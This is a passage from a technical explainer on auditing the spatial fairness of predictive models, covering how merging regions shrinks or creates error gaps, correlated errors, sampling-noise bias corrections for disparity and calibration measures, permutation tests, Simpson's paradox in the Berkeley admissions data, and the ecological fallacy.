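Merging can raise the gap around a particular place, even though it cannot raise a correctly weighted average gap or the largest gap on the map. An auditor who starts in District 3 finds a gap of 0.10. Adding District 1 raises the region's true positive rate from 0.80 to 0.85 and the gap to 0.15. Adding District 2 lowers the rate to 220/300 and the gap to about 0.03, and adding District 4 brings the gap to zero. The gap grew at the first step because both districts were above the citywide rate and District 1 was further above it. This is consistent with both theorems, since a region's gap can be larger than the gap of one part and smaller than that of another.

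Randon-Furling, Olteanu and Lucquiaud (2018), in *From urban segregation to spatial structure detection*, found real curves of this shape in Paris. Starting from each IRIS area in turn, they repeatedly added the nearest remaining area until they had covered the city. At each step they compared the region's income distribution with that of Paris as a whole. For some starting points in the 13th arrondissement, the difference shrank at first and then grew again. These starting points were in fairly mixed neighbourhoods, but the expanding region took in much poorer areas at the edge of the city before it reached enough of the wealthier areas near the centre. The curves measure residents' incomes, not a model's errors, but a model that erred in opposite directions in rich and poor areas could produce the same pattern.

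The guarantees also need a reference population that stays the same. District 1 has a true positive rate of 0.90, against 190/300 (about 0.63) for everyone outside it, a gap of about 0.27. The same comparison for District 3 gives a gap of only about 0.13. Merging the two districts into the western half gives a rate of 0.85, against 0.55 in the eastern half. The resulting gap of 0.30 is larger than either district's gap because the merge removed District 3, with its high rate, from the population that District 1 was compared with.

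A version of the second theorem holds for ECE if the auditor uses the same confidence bins in every region. Each combination of region and bin then acts as a cell, and merging regions only merges cells, so the merged region's ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of its parts' ECEs. But Fernandes Machado and colleagues redraw their quantile bins for each region, so a merged region's bins are not unions of its parts' bins.

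A small example shows how this can raise the error. Two districts have 200 people each, and the auditor splits each district into a lower-scoring half and a higher-scoring half.

| | Score 0.10 | Score 0.40 | Score 0.60 | Score 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the first district | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| People in the second district | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Observed rate of positives | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

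The model is wrong only about people with scores of 0.40 and 0.60, half of whom have positive outcomes at each score. Those two scores share the lower bin in the first district and the upper bin in the second. In both cases the bin's average score and observed rate are 0.50, so each district has an ECE of zero. When the auditor merges the districts and redraws the bins, the scores of 0.10 and 0.40 fall in the lower bin and those of 0.60 and 0.90 in the upper one. The lower bin has an average score of 0.25 and an observed rate of 0.30, and the upper bin has an average of 0.75 and a rate of 0.70, so the merged region has an ECE of 0.05.

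The theorem therefore cannot explain why every Paris arrondissement had a higher ECE than the city as a whole. Cancellation may still lower the city's ECE, but it has to outweigh any effect of the changing bins. The changing bins may also explain why the ECE around Montmartre rose again at the highest levels.

### How fast errors cancel

How quickly gaps shrink depends on whether neighbouring units have similar errors. In the simplest case the errors are independent, so knowing one unit's error doesn't help predict another's. Wadoux and Heuvelink (2025), in *Scientists yet to consider spatial correlation in assessing uncertainty*, illustrate this case with dice. A single die has a 33% chance of showing 3 or 4, while the average of 100 dice has a 99.7% chance of lying between 3 and 4, because high and low rolls offset each other. If $m$ units of equal size have independent errors with mean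 zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error of the merged region is $\sigma/\sqrt m$, so merging four units halves the error and merging 100 divides it by ten.

Errors in a predictive model are rarely so unrelated. If a valuation model has no information about a new metro station, it will undervalue homes in all the surrounding units. Wadoux and Heuvelink (2023), in *Uncertainty of spatial averages and totals of natural resource maps*, give the general formula for the variance of an average error, which adds a term for every pair of units:

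$$\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j\Bigr)=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\operatorname{Var}(d_j)+\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(d_i,d_j).$$

The covariance of two errors is positive if they tend to have the same sign. Suppose all units have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, so that each covariance is $\rho\sigma^2$. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and the formula becomes

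$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{m-1}{m}\,\rho\sigma^2=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With a correlation of zero, the variance is $\sigma^2/m$, as for dice. With a correlation of one, all the units have the same error and merging them cancels nothing. With a correlation $\rho$ between zero and one, the variance falls toward $\rho\sigma^2$ as more units are merged. The table gives the typical gap (the square root of the variance) when a single unit's typical gap is 0.10.

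| Units merged | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.05$ | $\rho=0.2$ | $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.071 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.071 |

When 100 units are merged, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between their errors leaves a gap more than twice as large as if the errors were independent. Most of the reduction also comes early. With a correlation of 0.2, merging 16 units halves the gap, and merging 100 shrinks it only slightly more.

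The same split appears in *TOPIQ* (2026), which deals with compressed scientific data and considers the total error of a block instead of its average error. The variance of the total has an independent part that grows in proportion to the number of points and a shared part that grows with the square of that number. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the shrinking and fixed terms of the formula above. In compressed data, the actual variance can be orders of magnitude larger than it would be if the errors were independent.

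Using a single correlation for all pairs is a simplification, because nearby units usually have more similar errors than distant ones. When errors vary this way, the regional error has no fixed floor and declines slowly as the region grows to include places too far apart to share the same errors. In their 2025 paper, Wadoux and Heuvelink simulated 1,000 maps with strongly correlated errors, then shuffled the values on each map to remove the correlation. They averaged the errors over squares of increasing size. As the squares grew almost 1,300-fold, from 100 to 129,600 square kilometres, the variance of the average fell by 99.9% on the shuffled maps and by 91.6% on the correlated ones. That left about 3% of the typical error on the shuffled maps and 29% on the correlated ones.

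When gaps are measured against the whole city, the formula with a single correlation also works only for regions much smaller than the city. These gaps average to zero across the city, so they cannot all be positively correlated with one another.

The correlation between errors varies from map to map, so it has to be measured. In Wadoux and Heuvelink's 2023 paper, the standardised errors of a machine-learning map of plant biomass in West Africa were only weakly correlated, so the regional averages were quite precise. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, cites work by Johnson and colleagues in which the variance left over after prediction, largely a result of spatial correlation, was the largest source of uncertainty for most land parcels.

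Some researchers use the average uncertainty of individual points as the uncertainty of a whole region, which ignores cancellation and overstates the uncertainty. Others assume that errors are independent and therefore almost all cancel, which understates it. An auditor who assumed independence would expect a gap to vanish sooner than it does, and might mistake a moderate gap in a large region for an exceptional one when neighbouring units simply had similar errors.

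### Where the variation goes

The variation that disappears between regions reappears inside them. Let $D$ be the gap of a unit drawn at random, with larger units more likely to be drawn, and let $R$ be the region that contains it. By the law of total variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[D\mid R]\bigr)+E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(D\mid R)\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the variance between the regions' average gaps, and the second is the average variance within the regions. The left side depends only on the units, so redrawing the regions cannot change it. When an auditor merges regions, the second term therefore rises by as much as the first falls.

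In the four-district city, the squared gaps are 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, and the total variance is their average, 0.025.

| Partition | Variance between regions | Average variance within regions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four districts | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.0250 |
| West and east | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.0250 |
| North and south | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |

Dividing the area into west and east keeps 90% of the variance visible, while dividing it into north and south hides all of it. Variance is slightly more sensitive to merging than the average absolute gap, which was 0.15 for both the four districts and the west–east division. The variance between regions falls whenever a region combines parts with different gaps, but the average absolute gap falls only when a region combines gaps of opposite sign.

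The same accounting applies when errors are correlated. The expected variance within a region of $m$ units is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(1-1/m)$. With a typical unit gap of 0.10, a correlation of 0.2 and 16 units per region, the total variance of 0.01 splits into 0.0025 between regions and 0.0075 within them. An auditor who looks only at regional figures therefore misses three quarters of the unfairness, measured as variance.

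### What the speed reveals

An auditor can use the speed of the fall to estimate how large the affected areas are. Suppose that errors come in patches of $q$ neighbouring units, that all units in a patch have the same error, and that different patches are independent. A region inside a single patch shows the full error. A region of $m$ units that covers several whole patches contains $m/q$ independent errors, so its typical gap is

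$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m/q}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{q}{m}}.$$

If the typical error is 0.10, a region of 100 units has a typical gap of 0.01 when each unit has its own error and 0.05 when units share errors in patches of 25. A curve that stays level for a long time before falling suggests a large patch around the starting point, while one that drops in the first few steps suggests a small patch or a starting point near the edge of a large one.

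The gap shrinks faster when the errors are concentrated in a single neighbourhood of a city where the model is otherwise accurate. If 10 units have a gap of 0.20 and the surrounding ones have almost none, a region of 20 units that includes those 10 has a gap of about 0.10, and a region of 40 has a gap of about 0.05. Doubling the region halves the gap, whereas independent errors would require four times as many units. This is dilution again, and the average absolute gap across the map hardly changes as the regions grow.

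Randon-Furling and colleagues measure this with what they call the radius of convergence, the number of units a growing region needs before its value comes within a chosen distance of the city's average and stays there. They applied it to social housing, which makes up 17.9% of homes in Paris, and set the distance at 5 percentage points. The west of the city has very little social housing and the north-east has a great deal, and both lie on the city's edge. But regions that started in the west needed two to four times as many units to converge as those that started in the north-east. The researchers interpret this difference, which a map of local rates alone would not have shown, as a sign that the west is more secluded from the rest of the city.

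The value must stay near the average, not just reach it, because the gap can shrink and then grow again, as it does in the 13th arrondissement. An auditor who stopped at the first small gap would underestimate the affected area. The edge of the city also affects the result, because a region that reaches it can only grow inwards, towards places that may be quite different from those just beyond the boundary.

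Whole cities differ in the same way. *A comparative, multiscalar, and multidimensional study of residential segregation* (2026) measures how unevenly non-Western migrants live across seven European capitals, starting with squares 100 metres wide. Madrid is among the most segregated at that scale, along with Rome and Berlin, but the least segregated at the largest scale. Lisbon's segregation is similarly low at the larger scales, but much lower than Madrid's at the finest one. A model that served migrants worse than other residents could have equally small gaps between large regions in both cities, but much larger gaps between neighbouring blocks in Madrid than in Lisbon.

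Small samples can also make the gap shrink quickly. When a unit contains only a few cases, its measured error is partly due to chance, and these chance errors are independent from one unit to the next. When $m$ units are merged, they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, just as real errors would if they were independent across units. An auditor therefore can't tell from the speed of the fall alone whether the model is wrong in many small places or the samples are too small to measure its error.

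## Two causes of shrinkage that are not cancellation

Gaps can shrink as regions grow even if the model's errors never offset one another. One cause is overlap, since a growing region makes up more of the city that the auditor compares it with. The other is sampling noise, which makes even a perfectly fair model look unfair in small regions and decreases as regions include more people.

### Overlap with the city

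Suppose a region contains a share $s$ of the city's future repayers. Let $r_{\text{in}}$ be the true positive rate inside the region and $r_{\text{out}}$ the rate outside it. The city's rate is the weighted average of the two:

$$r_{\text{city}}=s\,r_{\text{in}}+(1-s)\,r_{\text{out}}.$$

Subtracting this from $r_{\text{in}}$ gives the region's gap from the city:

$$r_{\text{in}}-r_{\text{city}}=(1-s)\,(r_{\text{in}}-r_{\text{out}}).$$

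In a hypothetical city, four equal quarters lie in a row, with true positive rates of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 from west to east. An auditor starts with the westernmost quarter and adds the others one at a time.

| Quarters in the region | Share $s$ | Rate inside | Rate outside | Inside minus outside | Gap from the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
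| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | – | – | 0 |

The model's true positive rate is 0.20 lower inside the region than outside it, as long as anyone remains outside. The gap between the region's rate and the citywide rate still falls steadily to zero as the region grows.

Averaging the quarters' own gaps (−0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15) gives the same last column, so an auditor can't add overlap and cancellation as separate amounts. Gaps from a citywide rate must average to zero over the city, whatever the model does, and the factor $1-s$ is the part of the fall that this arithmetic guarantees. If the difference between inside and outside also falls, the auditor learns something about where the errors are.

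The relevant share depends on the measure. For a true positive rate, it is the region's share of actual positives, and for demographic parity, it is the region's share of all applicants. Under the published Paris definition of equalized odds, each true price band has its own share, so a district with 3% of the city's sales might have 12% of the city's top-band sales. ECE doesn't compare a region with a reference population, so there is no overlap.

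Overlap has little effect on the gap for small regions. It lowers the gap by 5% when a region is one of 20 equal districts, but by half when the region is half the city. The 7th arrondissement has 327 of the roughly 11,500 Paris sales, so comparing it with the rest of the city would raise the study's figure only from 0.625 to about 0.64. Overlap also can't explain the early drop around Champ-de-Mars, from 0.739 at level one to 0.449 at level two. The level-two region would need to hold about 40% of the city's sales to produce that drop, which is implausible for areas within two steps of the start. Overlap could matter much more by level nine.

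Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare patients with a general population that includes them. *Risk of Alzheimer’s Disease in Cancer Patients* compares deaths among cancer patients with the number expected from population rates. About 5% of women aged 45 or over have had breast cancer, and the paper puts the error in the relative risk from including them in the population at under 10%, as long as the measured ratio is below 3.

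### Comparing with everyone outside

An auditor can remove the factor $1-s$ by comparing the region with everyone outside it, or by dividing the gap from the city by $1-s$, which gives the same number. The cost is a noisier estimate when few people remain outside. If $N$ people in the city count towards the rate and the true rate is $p$ everywhere, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N\,s\,(1-s)}}.$$

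With $N=11{,}500$ and $p=0.5$, the standard error is 0.009 when the region holds half the people, 0.016 when it holds 90% and 0.047 when it holds 99%. At 99.9%, it is 0.15, because only about a dozen people are left outside.

Comparing a region with the whole city instead of with everyone else multiplies both the estimated gap and its standard error by $1-s$, where $s$ is the region's share of the city's future repayers. The smaller standard error therefore adds no information, and a significance test gives the same answer either way. The choice does matter when an auditor uses a fixed tolerance. For example, a region with 90% of the city's future repayers and a true positive rate 0.20 below everyone else's is only 0.02 below the citywide rate, so it passes a limit of 0.05.

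Once a region covers most of the city, the comparison also reflects the few areas left out more than the region itself. The outside population changes at every step, so merging can raise the gap, as it did for the western half of the four-district city. Stopping the merging when the region reaches half the city avoids the worst of these effects.

### Why a fair model shows gaps

Suppose a model has the same true positive rate $p$ in every region. In a region with $n$ future repayers, the measured rate will differ from $p$ by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The differences average to zero, but an auditor who takes absolute values turns every one of them into a positive number. For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected absolute error is therefore about

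$$E\,|\hat p-p|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

| People or sales, $n$ | Comparable group in the Paris data | Expected absolute error at $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Average IRIS area | 0.11 |
| 575 | Average arrondissement | 0.017 |
| 11,500 | Whole city | 0.004 |

A model with no local errors would therefore produce a falling curve much like the one an auditor expects from cancellation. The noise is greater for equalized odds because each rate uses only homes in one true price band. An average arrondissement has about 115 sales per band, which raises the expected error at $p=0.5$ to 0.037. An average IRIS area has only two or three sales per band.

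Taking a maximum adds to the problem because it selects the entry with the largest random error. If the 25 entries in the Paris measure were independent and equally noisy, the largest would on average be about 2.25 standard deviations from zero, nearly three times the average distance for a single entry. The actual multiple is different because the five shares within a true band add up to 1 and some entries are noisier than others.

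The band with the fewest sales often determines the result. Suppose the model has a 46% chance of putting a top-band home in the right band in every region, and one region has only two top-band sales. The share it gets right in that region can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. About half the time it is 0 or 1, which gives a gap of at least 0.46 even though the model treats every region alike. The Paris measure also takes the maximum over regions, and a finer partition makes the entries both noisier and more numerous.

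*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives an example from COMPAS, a widely used dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants. Among 6,172 defendants in six racial groups, the largest difference in error rates between groups was 1.000, the highest possible value. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 records reduced it to 0.296.

### Correcting disparities across many regions

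Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that three common summaries of unfairness have this upward bias: the average absolute deviation, the largest deviation from the mean, and the variance between groups. When they simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, every summary they tested overstated the true disparity, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. An auditor can therefore find more unfairness across small areas than across larger regions even if the model's true rates vary equally across both.

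For the variance, the bias has an exact form. If $\mu_k$ is the true rate in region $k$, $Y_k$ the measured rate and $\sigma_k^2$ the sampling variance of $Y_k$, then across $K$ regions

$$E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y)\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2.$$

An auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. Suppose four regions have 50 future repayers each, and the model approves 41, 37, 33 and 39 of them.

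1. Compute the rates: 0.82, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.75.
2. Compute the variance between them by adding the squared deviations from the mean and dividing by $K-1=3$. The result is 0.00467, a standard deviation of 0.068.
3. Estimate each region's sampling variance as $Y_k(1-Y_k)/n_k$. The average is 0.00368.
4. Subtract: 0.00467 − 0.00368 = 0.00099. If the result is negative, report zero.
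5. Take the square root. The corrected standard deviation is 0.031, less than half the original.

In very small regions, dividing by $n_k-1$ in step 3 is better, because dividing by $n_k$ makes the correction slightly too small. No estimate is possible for a region with only one person.

Auditors often obtain uncertainty intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing people with replacement from each region many times and recalculating the result. This adds a second layer of sampling noise to the first. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance, 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value of zero in 1,000 trials. Their remedy is to subtract roughly twice the usual amount from each bootstrap result:

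$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k},$$

where $Y_k^*$ is the rate in the redrawn sample. The new intervals contained the truth in 99.7% of trials with equal group sizes.

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed between racial groups and between age groups, but both corrected intervals included zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites evidence that auditors who ignore noise both raise false alarms about small groups and overlook small but real disparities in large ones.

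### Correcting calibration error

ECE adds up absolute differences, so it has the same bias. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, point out that even if a model is right on average in every bin, the observed frequencies in a finite sample will differ from the stated confidence, and the ECE will be above zero. For $n$ predictions in $B$ equal bins, with true frequencies near $p$, the formula for a single rate gives an expected ECE of about

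$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)B}{\pi n}}$$

for a perfectly calibrated model. With 90 predictions, five bins and $p=0.5$, that is 0.094.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because noise can only raise an absolute error of zero but raises or lowers a large error about equally often. The table shows this for bins of 18 predictions, assuming normally distributed noise and frequencies near 0.5.

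| True error in each bin | Expected measured error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 |
| 0.05 | 0.102 |
| 0.10 | 0.126 |
| 0.20 | 0.204 |

An auditor therefore cannot correct a measured ECE by subtracting a perfect model's ECE. If the true error were 0.10, subtracting the perfect model's 0.094 from the measured 0.126 would leave only 0.032.

Squared errors are easier to correct. Kumar and colleagues analysed a method from weather forecasting that subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin's squared gap:

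$$\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left[\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

Suppose a bin has 18 sales and an average confidence of 0.50, and 11 predictions are right. The gap is 0.111 and its square is 0.0123. Subtracting the noise term, 0.0140, gives a slightly negative value, so this bin provides no evidence of miscalibration. The auditor should keep negative values when adding up the bins, or the bias returns. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the number of predictions needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it.

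For ordinary ECE, they proposed a simulation that they described as heuristic. The auditor draws new frequencies at random around the observed ones, calculates how much this raises the ECE on average, and subtracts that increase from the original ECE. For a well-calibrated model, this removes too little of the bias, because the observed frequencies already differ from the confidence by chance. With normal noise and a true error of zero, about 59% of the bias remains, so the average corrected ECE in the 90-prediction example would be about 0.055 instead of zero.

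Roelofs and colleagues instead proposed choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method, ECE-sweep, uses bins with equal numbers of predictions and keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises with confidence. A dip suggests that the bins have become too small. The squared-error correction worked better for perfectly calibrated models, and ECE-sweep worked better for miscalibrated ones. A drawback in regional audits is that ECE-sweep may give each region a different number of bins, so a merged region's ECE can exceed the average ECE of its parts.

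### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ECE-sweep, for example to measure the calibration of language models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). A newer method avoids the upward bias by using different data to find an error and to measure it. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, first fit a curve on part of the data to predict whether outcomes are more or less frequent than the model states. They then test those predictions on the rest. If $c_i$ is the stated probability for case $i$, $y_i$ the outcome and $\hat g(c_i)$ the frequency on the fitted curve, the estimate is the average over the held-out cases of

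$$\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(c_i)-c_i\bigr)\,(y_i-c_i).$$

When a model is calibrated, the held-out outcomes are no more likely to match the predicted direction than to go against it, so the average is zero apart from noise. When the model is miscalibrated, predicting the wrong direction lowers the estimate. On average, the estimate therefore never exceeds the true error. The procedure holds out each part of the data in turn, so every case is used both to predict the direction and to estimate the error.

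Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no models, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true calibration errors. Most estimators that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. The default version of V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error, but it was not significantly more accurate than ordinary ECE with equally filled bins. The smallest test set had 915 cases, about ten times as many as a typical level-one region in Paris. They also proved that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting.

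Two other papers provide uncertainty intervals. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds on the squared-error correction, and *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) covers the absolute error, including the difficult case of a perfectly calibrated model.

In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) measure calibration error for many groups at once. They sort each group's cases by score, rather than binning them, and find the range of scores over which outcomes and scores differ most in total. They then scale each group's error by its expected noise and take the maximum across groups. They found that the maximum became noisy without this scaling.

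In a regional audit, this scaling makes a small region's errors look smaller. A region with 90 of a city's 11,500 sales gets a weight of about $\sqrt{90/11{,}500}$, or 0.09, if its scores resemble the city's. An error of 0.20 there counts as much as an error of 0.018 across the whole city. The scaled error is useful for judging how strong the evidence is, but an auditor who wants to know how badly the model performs for the region's residents also needs the unscaled error.

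### Shuffling locations

The noise is hard to calculate with a formula when a measure combines maxima, redrawn bins and overlapping regions. An auditor can instead estimate it by shuffling people's locations. Each person keeps their prediction and outcome but gets someone else's location, so each region keeps its number of people while any link between place and error disappears. The auditor then recalculates the whole curve with the same regions and binning rules, and repeats the shuffle and recalculation perhaps 999 times. At each region size, the 999 values show what chance produces when error is unrelated to place.

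If the real curve starts well above the shuffled ones and joins them as the regions grow, the small regions contain real errors that larger regions hide. If it stays among them at every region size, the data provide no evidence of local errors, although the samples may be too small to detect them. For a region size chosen in advance, the auditor can compute a p-value by counting the shuffled values at least as large as the real one, adding 1, and dividing by 1,000. Auditors who search many starting points for the worst curve need a stricter test.

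*Inequality and income segregation in Brazilian cities* uses randomisation for a similar purpose, to estimate how far small areas bias a measure of segregation.

The shuffle has to match the fairness definition. Shuffling locations among everyone tests whether predictions and outcomes have the same joint distribution everywhere, which is false in any city with expensive and cheap districts. A model could therefore satisfy equalized odds and still fail the test. To test equalized odds, the auditor should shuffle locations only among people with the same true outcome. This keeps each region's mix of outcomes and removes only the link between location and prediction among people with the same outcome.

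For calibration, the auditor can shuffle locations among people with nearly the same score. This tests whether a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate everywhere, but not whether that rate matches the score, so a model that is equally overconfident in every district would pass. To test for perfect calibration, the auditor should keep locations fixed and draw new outcomes from the predicted probabilities.

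All these versions treat people as independent. Two flats in one building may share a defect that is missing from the model's data, or sell cheaply in the same year because of building work next door. Shuffling separates them, so the shuffled curves vary too little and the real curve looks more unusual than it is. Shuffling whole buildings instead of individual flats reduces this problem. Shuffling also doesn't remove the effect of overlap on a real gap, so the auditor should compare each region with everyone outside it.

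### Noise in the Paris results

The formula for a perfectly calibrated model gives a rough estimate of how much of the Paris ECE could come from noise. The estimates below assume five equal bins and frequencies near 0.5. The figure of 90 sales is the average for level-one regions, not a count for either starting point.

| Region | Sales | ECE in the study | Expected ECE from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
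| Champ-de-Mars, level one | about 90 | 0.159 | 0.09 |
| Montmartre, level one | about 90 | 0.190 | 0.09 |
| 7th arrondissement | 327 | 0.170 | 0.05 |
| Whole city | about 11,500 | 0.028 | 0.01 |

All four measured values are higher than expected from noise alone, which suggests some real miscalibration. But noise would also make a perfectly calibrated model's ECE fall from about 0.09 in a level-one region to about 0.01 for the whole city, so sample size could explain much of the fall around Champ-de-Mars. The excess in the 7th arrondissement isn't clear evidence against the valuations, because the study's code redraws the price bands for each arrondissement and builds the confidence scores from them.

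Shuffling within true price bands would be especially informative for the equalized-odds column, which partly reflects the mix of homes sold. Homes around Champ-de-Mars would keep their true bands, so the shuffled curves would probably also start high and fall. The distance between the shuffled curves and the real one would indicate how much the valuations themselves contribute. Fernandes Machado and colleagues published their code but not the sales data, so outside researchers would need to obtain the data to run this check.

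## When merging regions creates or reverses a gap between demographic groups

When an auditor compares demographic groups instead of places, merging two districts can shrink a gap, but it can also create one that exists in neither district, hide one that exists in both, or reverse a gap's direction. These other effects can occur when the groups live in different parts of a city.

### Two districts and two groups

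Suppose a city has two districts, Hillside and Riverside, and two groups of loan applicants, A and B. In Hillside, a bank's model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay, and in Riverside it approves 50% of them. These rates are the same for both groups. But most of the group A applicants who would repay live in Hillside, and most of the group B applicants who would repay live in Riverside.

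| | Hillside | Riverside | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A's future repayers | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of group B's future repayers | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| True positive rate, group A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| True positive rate, group B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Suppose both groups have a rate of 0.90 in one district and 0.50 in the other, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in the first district. Group A's citywide rate is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, and group B's is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.58. The city therefore has a gap of 0.24, although neither district has a gap. The triangle inequality guarantees that a correctly weighted average gap between places does not grow after a merger, but that guarantee does not apply here because each group has its own district weights.

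Now suppose that half of each group's future repayers live in each district. In Hillside, the model approves 80% of future repayers in group A and 60% in group B. In Riverside, these rates are reversed. The opposite gaps cancel citywide, where the model approves 70% of future repayers in each group. The pooled audit therefore shows no gap, even though the groups' approval rates differ by 20 points within each district.

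A single formula covers both cases. Let $w_{Aj}$ be the share of group A's future repayers who live in district $j$ and $r_{Aj}$ the group's true positive rate there, and likewise for B. A bar marks the average of the two groups' values. Then

$$r_A-r_B=\sum_j \bar w_j\,(r_{Aj}-r_{Bj})+\sum_j (w_{Aj}-w_{Bj})\,\bar r_j.$$

The first sum comes from differences between neighbours, and the second from differences in where the groups live. In the first example, the sums are 0 and 0.24, respectively. In the second example, both are 0, the first because its two terms cancel.

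The second sum also cannot exceed the spread between the highest and lowest $\bar r_j$ multiplied by the *index of dissimilarity*, $\tfrac12\sum_j|w_{Aj}-w_{Bj}|$. This common measure of segregation equals the share of one group that would have to move to match the other group's distribution. In the first example, the index is 0.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the gap of 0.24 is the largest possible for that spread and level of segregation. In a city where both groups are distributed identically across areas, the index is 0 and this kind of gap cannot arise.

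The two sums can also have opposite signs. Suppose the residential pattern is the same as in the first example, but group A's rates are lower, at 0.85 in Hillside and 0.45 in Riverside. Group B's rate is now 0.05 higher than group A's in both districts, yet its citywide rate is 0.58, against 0.77 for group A. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

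The best-known example of the paradox involves university departments instead of districts. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published an analysis of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Overall, Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The six largest departments accounted for over a third of all applicants, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* lists their results.

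| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments but a lower rate overall. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. In the formula above, the pooled gap of about 14 percentage points combines roughly 18 points in men's favour from where people applied with 3.5 points in women's favour from differences in admission rates within departments.

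Another way to remove the effect of department choice is to calculate both sexes' admission rates using the same mix of departments. The University of Pennsylvania did this and got 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of that difference comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, because the differences in the other five departments nearly cancel. An adjusted average can therefore hide opposite gaps, as a pooled one can, so an auditor still needs each department's rates.

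Whether the adjusted figure is the right one depends on what an investigator wants to know. It is the better test of whether admissions committees favoured men over women who applied to the same department. It offers no explanation of why women applied to departments that rejected most people, or of why those departments had so few places for their applicants. (According to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), the discrimination lawsuit that many retellings mention never happened.)

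### Inferring group gaps from area averages

The Berkeley investigators knew each applicant's sex, but auditors often know only a district's error rate and demographic make-up. If they infer that a group has a high error rate from the high error rates of districts where it is numerous, they commit the *ecological fallacy*, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from data about areas. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used literacy data from the 1930 US census to show how wrong such conclusions can be.

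| Level of data | Correlation of illiteracy with being Black | Correlation of illiteracy with being foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| 48 states | 0.773 | −0.526 |
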